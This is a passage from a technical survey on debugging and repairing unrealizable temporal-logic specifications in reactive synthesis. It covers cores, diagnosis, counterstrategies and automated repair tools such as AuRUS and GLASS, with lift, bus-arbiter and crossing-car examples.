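| Start, Wait, Visit 3 | The same. |
| Wait and any two of Visit 1, Visit 2 and Visit 3 (three cores) | Nobody presses a button, so the lift cannot return from the lower floor to the higher one. |
| Adjacent, Wait, Answer 1, Visit 3 | Somebody calls the lift to floor 1, and nobody presses a button after that. |

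The last core is the least obvious. The request at floor 1 is still active when the lift arrives, so the lift may move up once, but Adjacent lets it go only to floor 2. By then the request has disappeared, so the lift can never reach floor 3. Without Adjacent, it could jump from floor 1 to floor 3.

### Why one core is not enough

Wait is the only guarantee in all six cores, so it is the only one that an engineer could remove or weaken on its own to make the specification realizable. Removing Visit 3, for example, eliminates four of the cores but leaves two, one of which consists of Start, Wait and Visit 2.

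An engineer who wants to keep Wait has to change several guarantees, at least one from every core. A set that shares a member with every core is called a hitting set. Removing a hitting set always makes the specification realizable, because every unrealizable set of guarantees contains a core and no core is left. If the removed set misses a core, that core remains and the specification is still unrealizable.

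The smallest hitting set without Wait is Visit 2 and Visit 3. Without those two guarantees, the lift can rest at floor 1 and leave only to answer requests. That is probably closer to what a building owner wants than a lift that goes up without being called, even though it takes two changes instead of one. The cores show which changes would work, but choosing among them depends on the lift's purpose.

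### How common are multiple cores?

Maoz and Shalom tested their algorithms on 40 unrealizable specifications that third-year computer science students had written for Lego robots, and on 30 synthetic variants of the bus arbiter and the data buffer. Twenty-eight of the student specifications (70%) had more than one core, nine had at least 10, and four had at least 100. An engineer who sees and fixes only one core will therefore often find that the specification is still unrealizable.

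Punch found every core within 10 minutes for 36 of the student specifications, but for only five or six of the synthetic ones, depending on the version of the algorithm. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of guarantees, so no algorithm can always list them quickly. Finding the guarantees that all cores share is much easier, because it requires finding only one core and then running one check for each guarantee in it.

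The next table shows QuickCore's running time as a fraction of delta debugging's. A value of 0.5 means that QuickCore took half as long.

| Time taken by delta debugging | Student specifications, 2015 | Student specifications, 2017 | Synthetic specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 s | 0.79 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 to 1 s | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 10 s | none | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 10 to 100 s | none | 0.06 | 0.30 |
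| over 100 s | none | 0.015 | 0.20 |

QuickCore was slower only where both algorithms finished almost immediately. On the slowest student specifications, it was more than 60 times faster. It typically needed only 11% to 20% fewer realizability checks, so most of the gain must come from making each check faster.

The cores averaged about 5 guarantees, in specifications with about 25. The students had never written temporal logic before the class, and Maoz and Shalom do not know whether engineers' specifications would give similar results.

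They also corrected an error in how earlier tools handled formulas that need helper variables to fit the GR(1) form. In one example, a helper variable a starts out false, and the guarantees are that the output b is true at step 0 and that b always equals a. If a tool minimizes only the engineer's guarantees and treats the helper's rules as fixed, it reports those two guarantees as the core. The correct core also includes the rule that a starts out false, because a controller can meet both guarantees if a may start out true.

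### Model-based diagnosis

Engineers use model-based diagnosis to find the faulty part of a machine from its misbehavior. *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2010) adapts this method to specifications. A diagnosis is a set of items that makes the specification realizable if all of them are relaxed, but not if only some are. If the items are guarantees, the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the cores. The algorithm computes cores as it needs them and returns the smallest diagnoses first.

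The items can also be outputs. To relax an output, the tool lets each guarantee use its own private copy of it, so that guarantees can no longer conflict over its value. Take the inputs r₁ and r₂, the outputs g₁ and g₂, and three guarantees:

- P: □(¬r₁ → g₁)
- Q: □(r₁ → ¬g₁)
- R: □◇((r₁ ↔ g₁) ∧ (r₂ ↔ g₂))

P and Q together force g₁ to be the opposite of r₁, while R requires the two to be equal infinitely often. The cores are {P, R} and {Q, R}, since the environment can defeat {P, R} by keeping r₁ false forever and {Q, R} by keeping it true forever. An engineer who saw only {P, R} might rewrite P, but the specification would stay unrealizable because Q and R would still conflict. The diagnoses are {R}, {P, Q} and {g₁}. The output g₂ is in none of them, so the fault in R must lie in the part about g₁.

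A larger test used a buffer that passes data from five senders to two receivers, with 110 properties. The researchers added a guarantee that the buffer never stores data. The tool found a core of seven guarantees, which explained why the buffer could not serve sender 4. Changing the rule for sender 4 would not have fixed the specification, because each of the other senders had a matching core. The diagnosis contained only the added guarantee and the output it restricts.

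Across 30 faulty specifications, cores gave 358 candidates for a single change and diagnosis gave 226. Excluding outputs, the counts were 177 and 85. Diagnosis took about five times as long, mainly because each additional check covers nearly the whole specification instead of a small part.

The method cannot identify a faulty assumption because the researchers treat all assumptions as correct. If the tool could replace an assumption with "false", the environment could never satisfy the assumptions and every controller would succeed, so every assumption would count as a diagnosis. In six of the 30 test cases, the researchers had created the fault by deleting an assumption, so the diagnosis could only suggest weakening correct guarantees.

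### Counterstrategies

A core identifies which guarantees conflict, but the engineer may still not see why. The counterstrategy, the environment's rule for defeating every controller, explains why they conflict. A tool computes the counterstrategy by solving the same game for the environment instead of the controller. Let Pre′(R) be the set of states from which the environment can choose inputs that force the next state into R, whatever outputs the controller picks.

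When every requirement restricts only the current step and the next, the tool can find how the environment wins while it computes the winning region in rounds. For each state it removes, it can record an input that either leaves the controller without a legal move or forces the game into a state removed earlier. The environment wins by following these inputs, in at most as many steps as there were rounds.

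For GR(1), Könighofer and colleagues take the formula for the winning region and exchange greatest and least fixed points, "and" and "or", and the two players. With Aᵢ for the environment's "infinitely often" conditions and Gⱼ for the controller's goals, as before, the environment wins from the states in

L = μZ. ⋃ⱼ νY. ⋂ᵢ μX. (¬Gⱼ ∪ Pre′(Z)) ∩ Pre′(Y) ∩ (Aᵢ ∪ Pre′(X))

The environment picks one goal Gⱼ to block. It then fulfils its own conditions A₁, A₂ and so on in a repeating cycle, so that the assumptions hold while the controller never reaches Gⱼ. It needs to remember only which goal it is blocking and which condition comes next. The outer fixed point, Z, covers cases where the environment cannot block the goal immediately. The controller may then reach the goal, but each time it does, the game drops to an earlier layer of Z, so this can happen at most k − 1 times from layer k.

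In some counterstrategies, the environment can ignore the controller's outputs. For example, it defeats the bus arbiter without assumptions by making one request and keeping the bus locked. If the arbiter has to choose first, under the assumption □◇a, the environment has to watch for the first grant so that it can lock the bus in that same step. The explanation then has to cover what happens after each possible choice by the arbiter.

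Such branches multiply quickly. Könighofer (2009) took a specification with 22 signals and 90 properties for a detailed bus arbiter serving two devices, and deleted the assumption that the bus becomes free again and again. The graph of the resulting counterstrategy was already very complex. For some larger specifications in the 2013 tests, the researchers stopped drawing the graph at 1,000 nodes.

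### Making counterstrategies smaller

The simplest way to shrink a counterstrategy is to compute it for a core. An environment that defeats every controller on a few guarantees also defeats every controller on the full set. For the arbiter with 90 properties and a deleted assumption, this reduced the graph from 27 nodes to 5. For an arbiter that serves five devices and has a different fault, it reduced the graph from more than 1,000 nodes to 43.

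Removing guarantees can also enlarge the graph, because the controller has more legal moves and the graph has to include the environment's response to each. Könighofer and colleagues say that the graph grew in one case, but their results show three, including one in which it grew from 7 nodes to 63. They counter this by removing outputs as well as guarantees from the core, so that the engineer does not have to consider outputs irrelevant to the conflict.

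A countertrace is an even simpler explanation: a single fixed sequence of inputs for which no output sequence satisfies the specification. The environment's inputs to the arbiter without assumptions are an example. Some unrealizable specifications have no countertrace because the environment can win only by reacting to the system's outputs. With the assumption □◇a, for instance, any fixed input sequence that satisfies the assumption unlocks the bus infinitely often, so someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could place the grants correctly.

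Even a list of several traces may not be enough. Suppose that at each step the controller sets g before the environment sets r, and that the two must match at least once, ◇(r ↔ g). The environment wins by always setting r to the opposite of g. But against any finite list of input sequences, a controller could observe the inputs until only one sequence on the list fit them, and then match the next input. Kress-Gazit and Torfah use an argument of this kind to show that some specifications need infinitely many traces to explain why they are unrealizable.

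Finding a countertrace exactly can take exponential time, so Könighofer and colleagues use a shortcut. Their tool tracks every position the game could be in after the inputs so far, and looks for a next input that the counterstrategy allows in every one. If there is none, the search fails. If the set of positions lies within an earlier one, the tool closes the trace into a loop. The search found a countertrace for 18 of the 30 specifications, and for 23 of the 29 whose core the tool could compute. None was longer than nine steps. The specifications were variants of two designs with artificial faults, so success rates may differ for other designs.

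### Playing against the environment

An engineer who writes an unrealizable specification usually has an implementation in mind and believes it works. RATSY, a tool that Könighofer and colleagues helped build, lets the engineer test that belief in a game. RATSY uses the counterstrategy to play the environment, and the engineer chooses the outputs. The engineer always loses, but may discover why while trying to win. The screen shows which goal the environment is blocking and how often the engineer can still reach it. If there is a countertrace, the engineer sees all of it from the start.

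An engineer can use the same game to find out why a realizable specification forbids a behavior they want. The engineer simulates the system and edits the resulting trace, and RATSY turns the edited trace into a new guarantee. If adding this guarantee makes the specification unrealizable, the original requirements rule out the desired behavior.

In one demonstration, the new guarantee prevents the arbiter from reassigning the bus while a certain input keeps changing. The countertrace changes that input at every step while both devices request the bus forever, so one device holds the bus and the other waits forever.

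Diagnosis identified two of the original guarantees where a single change could make the specification realizable. One was the guarantee to serve device 1. The other was in the core only because removing it would let the controller force the environment to break an assumption. That would make the specification realizable but would not help the waiting device. A diagnosis shows where a change can restore realizability, but the engineer still has to check that the change solves the problem.

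*Spectra* (2019) describes a more recent set of tools that offers similar help inside a programming editor. The tools highlight the guarantees in a core, print the counterstrategy as text or simulate it interactively, and can produce a much smaller summary of it.

### Specifications with numbers

The methods above search a finite game, so they do not apply directly to requirements on speeds or positions. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for short explanations instead in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. A shield is a component that overrides a learned controller when its next action would break a safety rule. Engineers can generate a shield automatically from a specification if the specification is realizable.

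In their first example, the input x and the output y are whole numbers, with two requirements:

- □(x < 2 → ○(y > 1))
- □(x ≥ 2 → y < x)

The environment can play x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible for a whole number. The researchers call this an unconditional explanation, because the environment's moves do not depend on y. To find it, the tool makes a copy of the variables for each of k steps and asks a solver whether

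∃x₀ ∃x₁ … ∀y₀ ∀y₁ … ¬φ

is true, where φ states that the requirements hold during those k steps. It tries k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible.

Some specifications have no unconditional explanation. The tool can then search for a conditional one, in which each input may depend on earlier outputs, by changing the quantifier order to ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ and so on. Another example in the paper has both an unconditional explanation with four steps and a conditional one with two, and it is not obvious which an engineer would find easier to follow.

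The two kinds of explanation can also point to different faults. In one of the researchers' cases, a simulated drone has to avoid obstacles in the wind. In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the specification allows wind that is too strong. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust and then a stronger one hits it from the opposite direction, so the specification also allows the wind to change unrealistically fast. Each explanation suggests a missing assumption about the wind. Repair tools can derive such assumptions automatically from counterstrategies.

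Conditional explanations take far longer to compute than unconditional ones. The researchers searched for both kinds in two versions of each of eight industrial specifications. With numbers translated into true-or-false variables beforehand, searches for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds. Searches for conditional explanations of up to 10 steps took 5 to 90 minutes, and when the limit was 20 steps, half of the searches produced no answer.

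### Do these explanations help engineers?

There is little evidence on whether these explanations help engineers. Maoz and Shalom say they did not test whether engineers find cores useful, and they leave open how a tool should present dozens of them. Könighofer and colleagues judge difficulty by the size of the graph and by their own experience with the game. Rodríguez and colleagues measure running times and illustrate their method with a drone example, but they also did not test it on users.

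*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) provides the closest look at people using such tools. The researchers followed 20 students through a semester of writing Spectra specifications for robots, a vacuum cleaner and a set of traffic lights, and collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 chat messages. They list unrealizability among the problems that keep synthesis from fulfilling its promise, and they mention a message about how hard it was to interpret a counterstrategy. They left the smaller summaries of counterstrategies and the repair tools out of the study after consulting their developers. No comparison group worked without the analysis tools, so the study cannot show how much time cores or counterstrategies save.

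*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch and tested 13 before and after they received an explanation method. The method explains counterexamples, which show how an existing design fails verification. An unrealizable specification has no design to inspect, so the results may not carry over. The test also had no control group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

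## How can an unrealizable specification be repaired automatically?

An unrealizable specification A → G can be repaired in two ways, by strengthening the assumptions A or by weakening the guarantees G. Repair tools generate changes of both kinds and keep those that make the specification realizable. The realizability check cannot show whether the new specification still describes the system the engineer wanted.

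### Four repairs for the arbiter

The bus arbiter must answer every request, never give two grants at once, and give no grant while the bus is locked. Without assumptions, this specification is unrealizable because the bus may stay locked forever. Each repair in the table makes it realizable if the arbiter reads its inputs before it chooses its outputs.

| Repair | What the arbiter may then do | Cost |
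|---|---|---|
| Assume that the bus is never locked, □a | alternate grants without reading the inputs | After a single lock, the arbiter no longer has to meet any guarantee. |
| Assume that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, □◇a | wait for an unlocked step, then give a grant | Someone has to establish that no lock lasts forever, and the wait has no limit. |
| Drop the lock rule | alternate grants without reading the inputs | Devices receive grants on a locked bus. |
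| Excuse an unanswered request while the bus is locked or the other device has the grant | give every grant to device 2 | Device 1 may never get a grant. |

Adding the assumption □a leaves the lock rule in the specification but prevents it from ever taking effect, because the rule applies only when the bus is locked and □a excludes that case. The same arbiter satisfies both this specification and the one without the lock rule. If the real hardware does lock the bus, that arbiter gives grants on the locked bus, whichever of the two specifications was used.

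The assumption □◇a is much milder because no finite lock violates it. However long a lock has lasted, the bus might still start unlocking again, and a grant given during the lock would then count as a violation. The arbiter must therefore obey the lock rule and the rule against simultaneous grants at every step. If the lock is permanent, the only failure is that requests go unanswered.

Adding an assumption B to a specification A → G amounts to weakening all the guarantees at once, because (A ∧ B) → G is equivalent to A → (B → G). *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that the system does not have to meet any of the guarantees once B is violated. Weakening a single guarantee instead keeps the others in force.

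The last repair in the table comes from Kress-Gazit and Torfah, who weaken only the guarantee that the arbiter answers requests. For device 1, this guarantee becomes □(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)), and device 2 gets the matching formula. The operator W is "weak until", and p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The arbiter has to answer a request once the bus is unlocked, except while the other device has the grant, and this exception has no time limit. The repair deals with the permanent lock, but an arbiter can satisfy all the guarantees and still starve device 1 by granting the bus to device 2 at every unlocked step.

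### Learning assumptions from counterstrategies

Most tools that add assumptions start from a counterstrategy, the environment's rule for defeating every controller. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Check whether the specification is realizable. If it is, stop.
2. If it is not, compute a counterstrategy.
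3. Find statements that are true in every run of the counterstrategy. The negation of any of them is a candidate assumption, because an environment that obeys it can no longer follow the counterstrategy.
4. Discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions. They would make the specification realizable only because no environment could satisfy it.
5. Add each remaining candidate in turn and go back to step 1.

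Each candidate starts a new branch of the search. The tool explores the branches with the fewest additions first and stops at a depth the user sets.

In the arbiter's counterstrategy, device 1 makes a request at step 0 and the bus stays locked forever. Several statements are true of this behavior, and each leads to a different assumption:

| True of the counterstrategy | Assumption that excludes it |
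|---|---|
| ◇□¬a: at some point the bus locks for good | □◇a: the bus is unlocked infinitely often |
| ◇(¬a ∧ ○¬a): some lock lasts two steps running | □(¬a → ○a): no lock lasts two steps running |
| ◇¬a: the bus is locked at some step | □a: the bus is never locked |
| ◇r1: device 1 makes a request | □¬r1: device 1 never makes a request |

Each of the first three assumptions makes the specification realizable. With the last one, the environment can still win by sending its request from device 2. A second round of the loop can then generate the assumption that device 2 never makes a request either. Adding both assumptions makes the specification realizable, but the arbiter then never receives a request.

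### Templates, patterns and interpolation

The methods differ mainly in how they find the statements in step 3. In *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011), by Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia, the engineer writes templates, which are formulas with blanks for variables. The tool fills the blanks in every way it can and keeps the results that are true of the counterstrategy. This works if the engineer guesses the right form, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

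Alur and colleagues derive the forms of the assumptions from the counterstrategy. Their tool searches the counterstrategy's graph for three patterns: states that every run visits, states that every run eventually stays in, and a state of the first kind together with its possible successors. Negating these patterns gives assumptions of the forms "never", "infinitely often" and "if this, then not that at the next step", all of which GR(1) allows. The engineer only has to choose which variables may appear. The researchers prove that the tool finds the strongest patterns of each form, so the negations are the weakest assumptions of that form for the chosen variables.

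Alur and colleagues test their tool on a lift with three floors, which may go up only if someone has pressed a button but must visit every floor infinitely often. The tool computed one counterstrategy, in which nobody ever presses a button, and generated three candidate assumptions to rule it out. It discarded one as inconsistent. Either of the other two made the specification realizable: someone presses a button infinitely often, or someone presses a button after every step without a request. Alur and colleagues prefer the first because it is weaker, which seems right, but both are false in an empty building. A tool that only adds assumptions cannot instead remove the requirement to visit the upper floors.

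A second test used a bus specification from which the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often had been deleted. The tool recovered the assumption from a counterstrategy with five states, after generating five candidates. A search through all combinations of up to two rounds used five counterstrategies, the largest with 25 states. This search also returned a pair of assumptions that device 0 makes no request after a step in which the bus is ready, and none after a step in which the bus is not ready. Together they mean that device 0 never requests the bus after the first step. They make the specification realizable but exclude a device that the bus should serve.

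Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, object that both methods depend on the engineer knowing roughly what is wrong. If the engineer picks variables that are not the cause, the new assumptions restrict the environment needlessly. Cavezza and Alrajeh's method does not require the engineer to choose variables. It uses William Craig's theorem that if two formulas contradict each other, there is a third formula, called an interpolant, that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables they share.

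The tool takes a single run of the counterstrategy and describes it, together with the assumptions, in one formula. A second formula states that the guarantees hold on this run. The two formulas contradict each other because the environment wins every run of its counterstrategy. Their interpolant gives a reason why the run violates the guarantees, without irrelevant variables, and its negation provides the new assumptions. Excluding one run is enough, because an environment that follows the counterstrategy is then no longer guaranteed to satisfy the assumptions. If the interpolant does not split into separate conditions on individual steps, that round produces no assumption.

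Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, show what interpolation does on a small protocol. The environment controls a request and a "clear" signal, and the controller sets a grant and a "valid" flag. The guarantees include:

- □((clear ∨ grant) → ○¬grant): there is no grant in the step after a clear or a grant.
- □(clear → ¬valid): the flag is false during a clear.
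- □◇(grant ∧ valid): valid grants occur infinitely often.

The environment wins by sending "clear" at every step. Interpolation first produces the assumption that "clear" is false infinitely often. This is too weak, because the environment can still send "clear" often enough to prevent every valid grant. The next assumption is □(¬valid → ○¬clear), which means that the environment never sends "clear" right after a step in which "valid" was false. This assumption is sufficient on its own.

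The assumption is also strange because it lets the controller stop the environment from ever sending "clear" again by keeping the flag false. There is no reason to expect a real device to behave this way unless it checks the flag before sending the signal.

Ye and Ruess also use interpolation, but for a different fragment of LTL. Their tool starts from the failed consistency check and doesn't compute counterstrategies. In their example, the controller must make b true one step after each a, but b may never be true two steps in a row. The repair adds the assumption that a is never true two steps in a row.

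### Removing assumptions that are no longer needed

The basic loop adds assumptions but never removes them. In the "clear" protocol, it would return both proposals, although the second makes the first redundant. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György call an assumption redundant if the others still exclude every counterstrategy found so far. Their algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes and, after each addition, removes any assumption that has become redundant.

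They ran the standard loop and their version for 24 hours on six specifications, along with a hybrid that keeps both the shortened and the full sets. The table shows how many repairs each found, with the most common number of added assumptions in brackets.

| Specification | Standard loop | Redundant assumptions removed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus with 2 devices | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
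| Bus with 4 devices | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| Bus with 8 devices | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Color-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

Removing redundant assumptions produced shorter but fewer repairs, and none for the largest bus. The hybrid found only three repairs for that bus, but one of them was part of all ten repairs from the standard loop, so each of those ten included at least one unnecessary assumption. The counts are somewhat inflated because the same assumption written in two ways counts as two repairs.

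Cavezza and colleagues conclude that the shorter repairs restrict the environment less, which is true when a short repair is part of a longer one, but not in general. On the bus with four devices, one repair is the single assumption that whenever the bus is not ready, it is ready one step later. This assumes much more about the hardware than the single assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often.

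### Is there a weakest assumption?

Weaker assumptions let the controller work in more environments, but *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* shows that there may be no weakest assumption that makes a specification realizable. Its example has an output y, inputs x₁ and x₂, and the requirement (y U x₁) ∨ (¬y U x₂), which means that either y stays true until x₁ becomes true, or y stays false until x₂ does.

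The controller can keep y true and wait if it may assume ◇x₁, or keep y false and wait if it may assume ◇x₂. Any assumption weaker than both must allow every environment that satisfies either one, so it can be no stronger than ◇x₁ ∨ ◇x₂. The specification is still unrealizable under that assumption, because the controller has to set y at step 0 without knowing which of x₁ and x₂ will eventually hold. The engineer therefore has to choose between two assumptions, neither weaker than the other.

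It is easy to weaken an assumption too much, even when one candidate is clearly weaker than another. The arbiter's goals conflict under the boundary condition ◇(r1 ∧ □¬a). A direct way to resolve the conflict is to assume the negation, □(r1 → ◇a), which means that after every request from device 1 the bus is unlocked at some point. Together with the same assumption for device 2, this looks like an improvement on □◇a, since the bus may stay locked once neither device wants it.

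It is not sufficient, because both devices can make a request at step 0 and the bus can be unlocked only at step 1. Both assumptions then hold, but the arbiter can serve only one device. It is sufficient to assume that whenever a request is still unanswered, the bus is unlocked then or later. After the arbiter has served one device, the other is still waiting, so the bus has to unlock again. This assumption is weaker than □◇a, but it is harder for a hardware engineer to confirm because it depends on the arbiter's own grants.

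*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* avoids formulas and works on the game itself, with a controller that chooses before it reads its inputs. Its method has two stages:

- **Forbidden moves.** The tool finds every environment move that leads from a position where the two players could still meet the specification by cooperating to one where they could not. The environment may not make these moves. The paper proves that this is the unique smallest set that rules out such dead ends without excluding any acceptable behavior, and that a tool can find it in time polynomial in the size of the game.
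- **Fair moves.** If the controller still cannot win, the tool marks further moves that the environment has to make infinitely often if it keeps having the opportunity. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The tool settles for a set from which it cannot remove any move.

An arbiter that has to choose first reaches a dead end only if the bus is locked in the same step as a grant. The computed assumption forbids this, so the arbiter can alternate grants regardless of its inputs, which leaves nothing for the second stage to do. The lock rule was meant to make the arbiter give way to whoever locks the bus. The assumption, although minimal, reverses this by making whoever locks the bus give way to the arbiter.

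The result can also be hard to read. Alur and colleagues note that the method produces an automaton, which may have no equivalent in LTL.

### Symbolic repair

A counterstrategy for a large specification can have thousands of states, and the methods above list them one by one. In *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (2019), Shahar Maoz, Jan Oliver Ringert and Rafi Shalom avoid listing individual states with two algorithms that represent whole sets of states at once. JVTS-Repair still uses counterstrategies, but in a compressed form that merges the states on a loop, and those leading to it, into larger units. GLASS doesn't use counterstrategies. For each kind of guarantee (initial, step-by-step and "infinitely often"), it computes assumptions of the same kind that secure the guarantees, and it returns one repair.

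*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) lists results for these algorithms on 11 specifications, eight of them written by students for robots. GLASS repaired all 11. JVTS-Repair produced between 1 and 289 repairs for each of eight specifications within the 10-minute limit. A new implementation of Alur and colleagues' method produced repairs for six. The symbolic methods therefore handle larger specifications better, although GLASS gives the engineer only one repair to accept or reject.

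### Changing the numbers

All of these methods treat the guarantees as correct, but a number in a guarantee may be slightly too strict. In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) repair such numbers for controllers that plan a limited time ahead, carry out the first action, and then plan again. Their tool translates the requirements and the physics of the system into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables. If the constraints have no solution, the solver isolates a small conflicting set, and the tool traces this set back to parts of the specification. The tool then computes how far the numbers in those parts must move, called the slack, before a solution exists.

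In one example, two cars approach a crossing at right angles. Both start at rest, 1 meter from the center. The controlled car has to accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², and the other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The cars must never both be within 0.5 meters of the center.

The other car is in this zone from 0.71 to 1.22 seconds after the start. The controlled car is in it from 0.63 to 1.10 seconds at its highest acceleration and from 0.82 to 1.41 seconds at its lowest, so it cannot avoid an overlap. There are three simple repairs:

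| Number to change | From | To about | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceleration of the controlled car | 1.5 m/s² | 0.67 m/s² | 0.83 |
| Highest acceleration of the controlled car | 2.5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 3.5 |
| Distance from the center that counts as the zone | 0.5 m | 0.14 m | 0.36 |

Letting the car start more gently is obviously a better repair than shrinking the zone. The smaller zone would be less than 30 centimeters across, narrower than any car. Ranking repairs only by the size of the numerical change would still favor shrinking the zone, because that change is smaller.

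Ghosh and colleagues limit the search to a predefined space of changes, which is meant to exclude unreasonable ones. Within that space, their algorithm always finds a repair that the chosen planning method can use, if one exists. They demonstrate it on driving problems and on an aircraft's electric power system. If a specification lists its assumptions separately, the algorithm can change those too, so it could repair a traffic specification by assuming that the other car drives more considerately. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which numbers the algorithm may change.

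### Searching with mutations

Brizzio and colleagues' tool, AuRUS, changes both assumptions and guarantees, and it accepts any LTL formula. It is a genetic algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidate specifications, combines and alters them at random, and retains the best. The first candidates are copies of the original specification with simple assumptions added, such as that some input is true infinitely often. AuRUS combines two specifications by moving part of a formula from one into the other, and it alters a specification by replacing a variable or an operator.

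Two mutations are enough to remove the arbiter's lock rule, □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)). Replacing a with "false" makes the formula forbid all grants. Then replacing "and" with "or" produces □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2), which only forbids simultaneous grants. Brizzio and colleagues count this as a repair because they start from a version of the arbiter without the lock rule, but an engineer who needed the lock would regard it as a deletion.

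AuRUS ranks a candidate S′ against the original S by a weighted sum:

f(S′) = α · status(S′) + β · synSim(S, S′) + γ · semSim(S, S′)

- **status** is 1 if S′ is realizable and its assumptions and guarantees can hold together. It is 0.5 if they can hold together but S′ is unrealizable, and lower if they contradict each other.
- **synSim** measures similarity of wording, by the share of subformulas that S and S′ have in common.
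- **semSim** measures similarity of behavior, by the share of traces that they have in common.

One combination of weights that worked well was 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Writing #(S, k) for the number of traces of length k that satisfy S, the last measure is:

semSim(S, S′) = ½ · [ #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k) ]

Counting traces exactly takes too long, so AuRUS translates the formula into an automaton and counts paths of length k that end in an accepting state. The estimate can be far off. For □(p → ○q) and k = 4, it is 108, while the exact count is 351. But AuRUS only needs to determine which of two formulas allows more traces. The researchers ranked the formulas within ten sets of 50 random formulas, using both methods at k = 10. The two rankings were identical for nine sets and differed in the position of two formulas in the tenth. Estimating took 2 seconds per set, compared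 with about 6,000 for exact counting.

The AuRUS evaluation used 26 unrealizable specifications, with ten runs for each. A run ended after 1,000 candidates or two hours. For comparison, the evaluation also included 1,000 random mutations of each specification. The table shows average results for some of the specifications.

| Specification | Assumptions | Guarantees | Repairs by AuRUS | Time | Repairs by random mutation |
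|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 0 | 3 | 467 | 15 minutes | 11 |
| Lift | 7 | 12 | 303 | 53 minutes | 0 |
| Self-balancing robot, version 2 | 7 | 7 | 618 | 23 minutes | 40 |
| Humanoid robot, version 503 | 1 | 17 | 3 | two-hour limit | 1 |
| Toy car, version 888 | 4 | 21 | 3 | two-hour limit | 4 |

AuRUS found at least one realizable repair in every run on all 26 specifications. On average it found 23 times as many repairs as random mutation, which did better on only three specifications. Most of the gain came from including realizability in the ranking. When the ranking left realizability out, AuRUS did no better than random mutation, and sometimes worse.

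The 100% success rate means that every run ended with a specification some controller can meet, but the repairs could still be wrong. For four of the five specifications taken from the literature, AuRUS found repairs equivalent to some that people had proposed by hand, which is better evidence that its repairs are right. It rarely found the same repairs as the other tools, and it matched GLASS's repair on only one of the 11 specifications they had in common. There are evidently many ways to make a specification realizable, and each method finds a different subset.

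### What makes a repair good

Weakness is an imperfect criterion for choosing an assumption, because a weak assumption may still be false and its weakness does not show which environments matter. The assumption that device 0 never requests the bus excludes behavior that will certainly occur, whereas the assumption that no lock lasts forever may exclude only a hardware failure. Neither assumption is logically weaker than the other. A tool cannot choose between them without information about the hardware, which the specification does not contain.

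Closeness to the original has a similar limitation, because a repair that restricts the environment can score the same as one that frees the arbiter from a safety rule. The full arbiter, with its rule against simultaneous grants but without its promises to answer requests, permits 16 combinations of values at each step. Dropping the lock rule raises this to 24. Over 20 steps, the trace length that AuRUS used in its tests, the original traces are all still allowed but make up only (16/24)²⁰, or 0.03%, of the new total. Assuming □a instead lowers the 16 combinations to 12, so all the remaining traces were allowed before, but only (12/16)²⁰, or 0.3%, of the original ones survive. Each repair therefore has one share of 100% and one near zero, which average to a semSim of 0.50.

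A trace count gives every trace the same weight, so a grant on a locked bus counts as much as a harmless change in the order of grants. An engineer could correct for this by marking some guarantees as fixed, which the tool then cannot change. This would have protected the lock rule, but it requires the engineer to know which guarantees matter most before seeing what is wrong with them.

Similarity of wording is even less reliable. Brizzio and colleagues combine the two measures because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a formula.

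Most of the researchers therefore leave the final choice to a person. Alur and colleagues let the user pick an assumption in each round of the loop, and Brizzio and colleagues say a domain expert has to review the repairs. This is sensible, but 467 repairs for a specification with three guarantees is a lot to review. Ranking the repairs helps only if it reflects what the engineer cares about. If an automatic search stops at the first realizable specification, the result depends on the order in which it tries candidates.

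There is little evidence on how well engineers choose among repairs. Alur, Cavezza, Brizzio and their colleagues counted repairs and measured their length, similarity or computing time, but did not test whether engineers pick the right one. In the bus experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had deleted it themselves.

A tool could make the review easier by showing what each repair changes. For a weakened guarantee, a satisfiability check can produce a trace that the new specification allows and the old one forbade, such as a grant on a locked bus. For a new assumption, it can produce an environment behavior that the controller no longer has to handle, such as a lock that lasts one step. A hardware engineer doesn't need to read temporal logic to say whether that behavior occurs.

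## Can rules written in ordinary language be checked this way?

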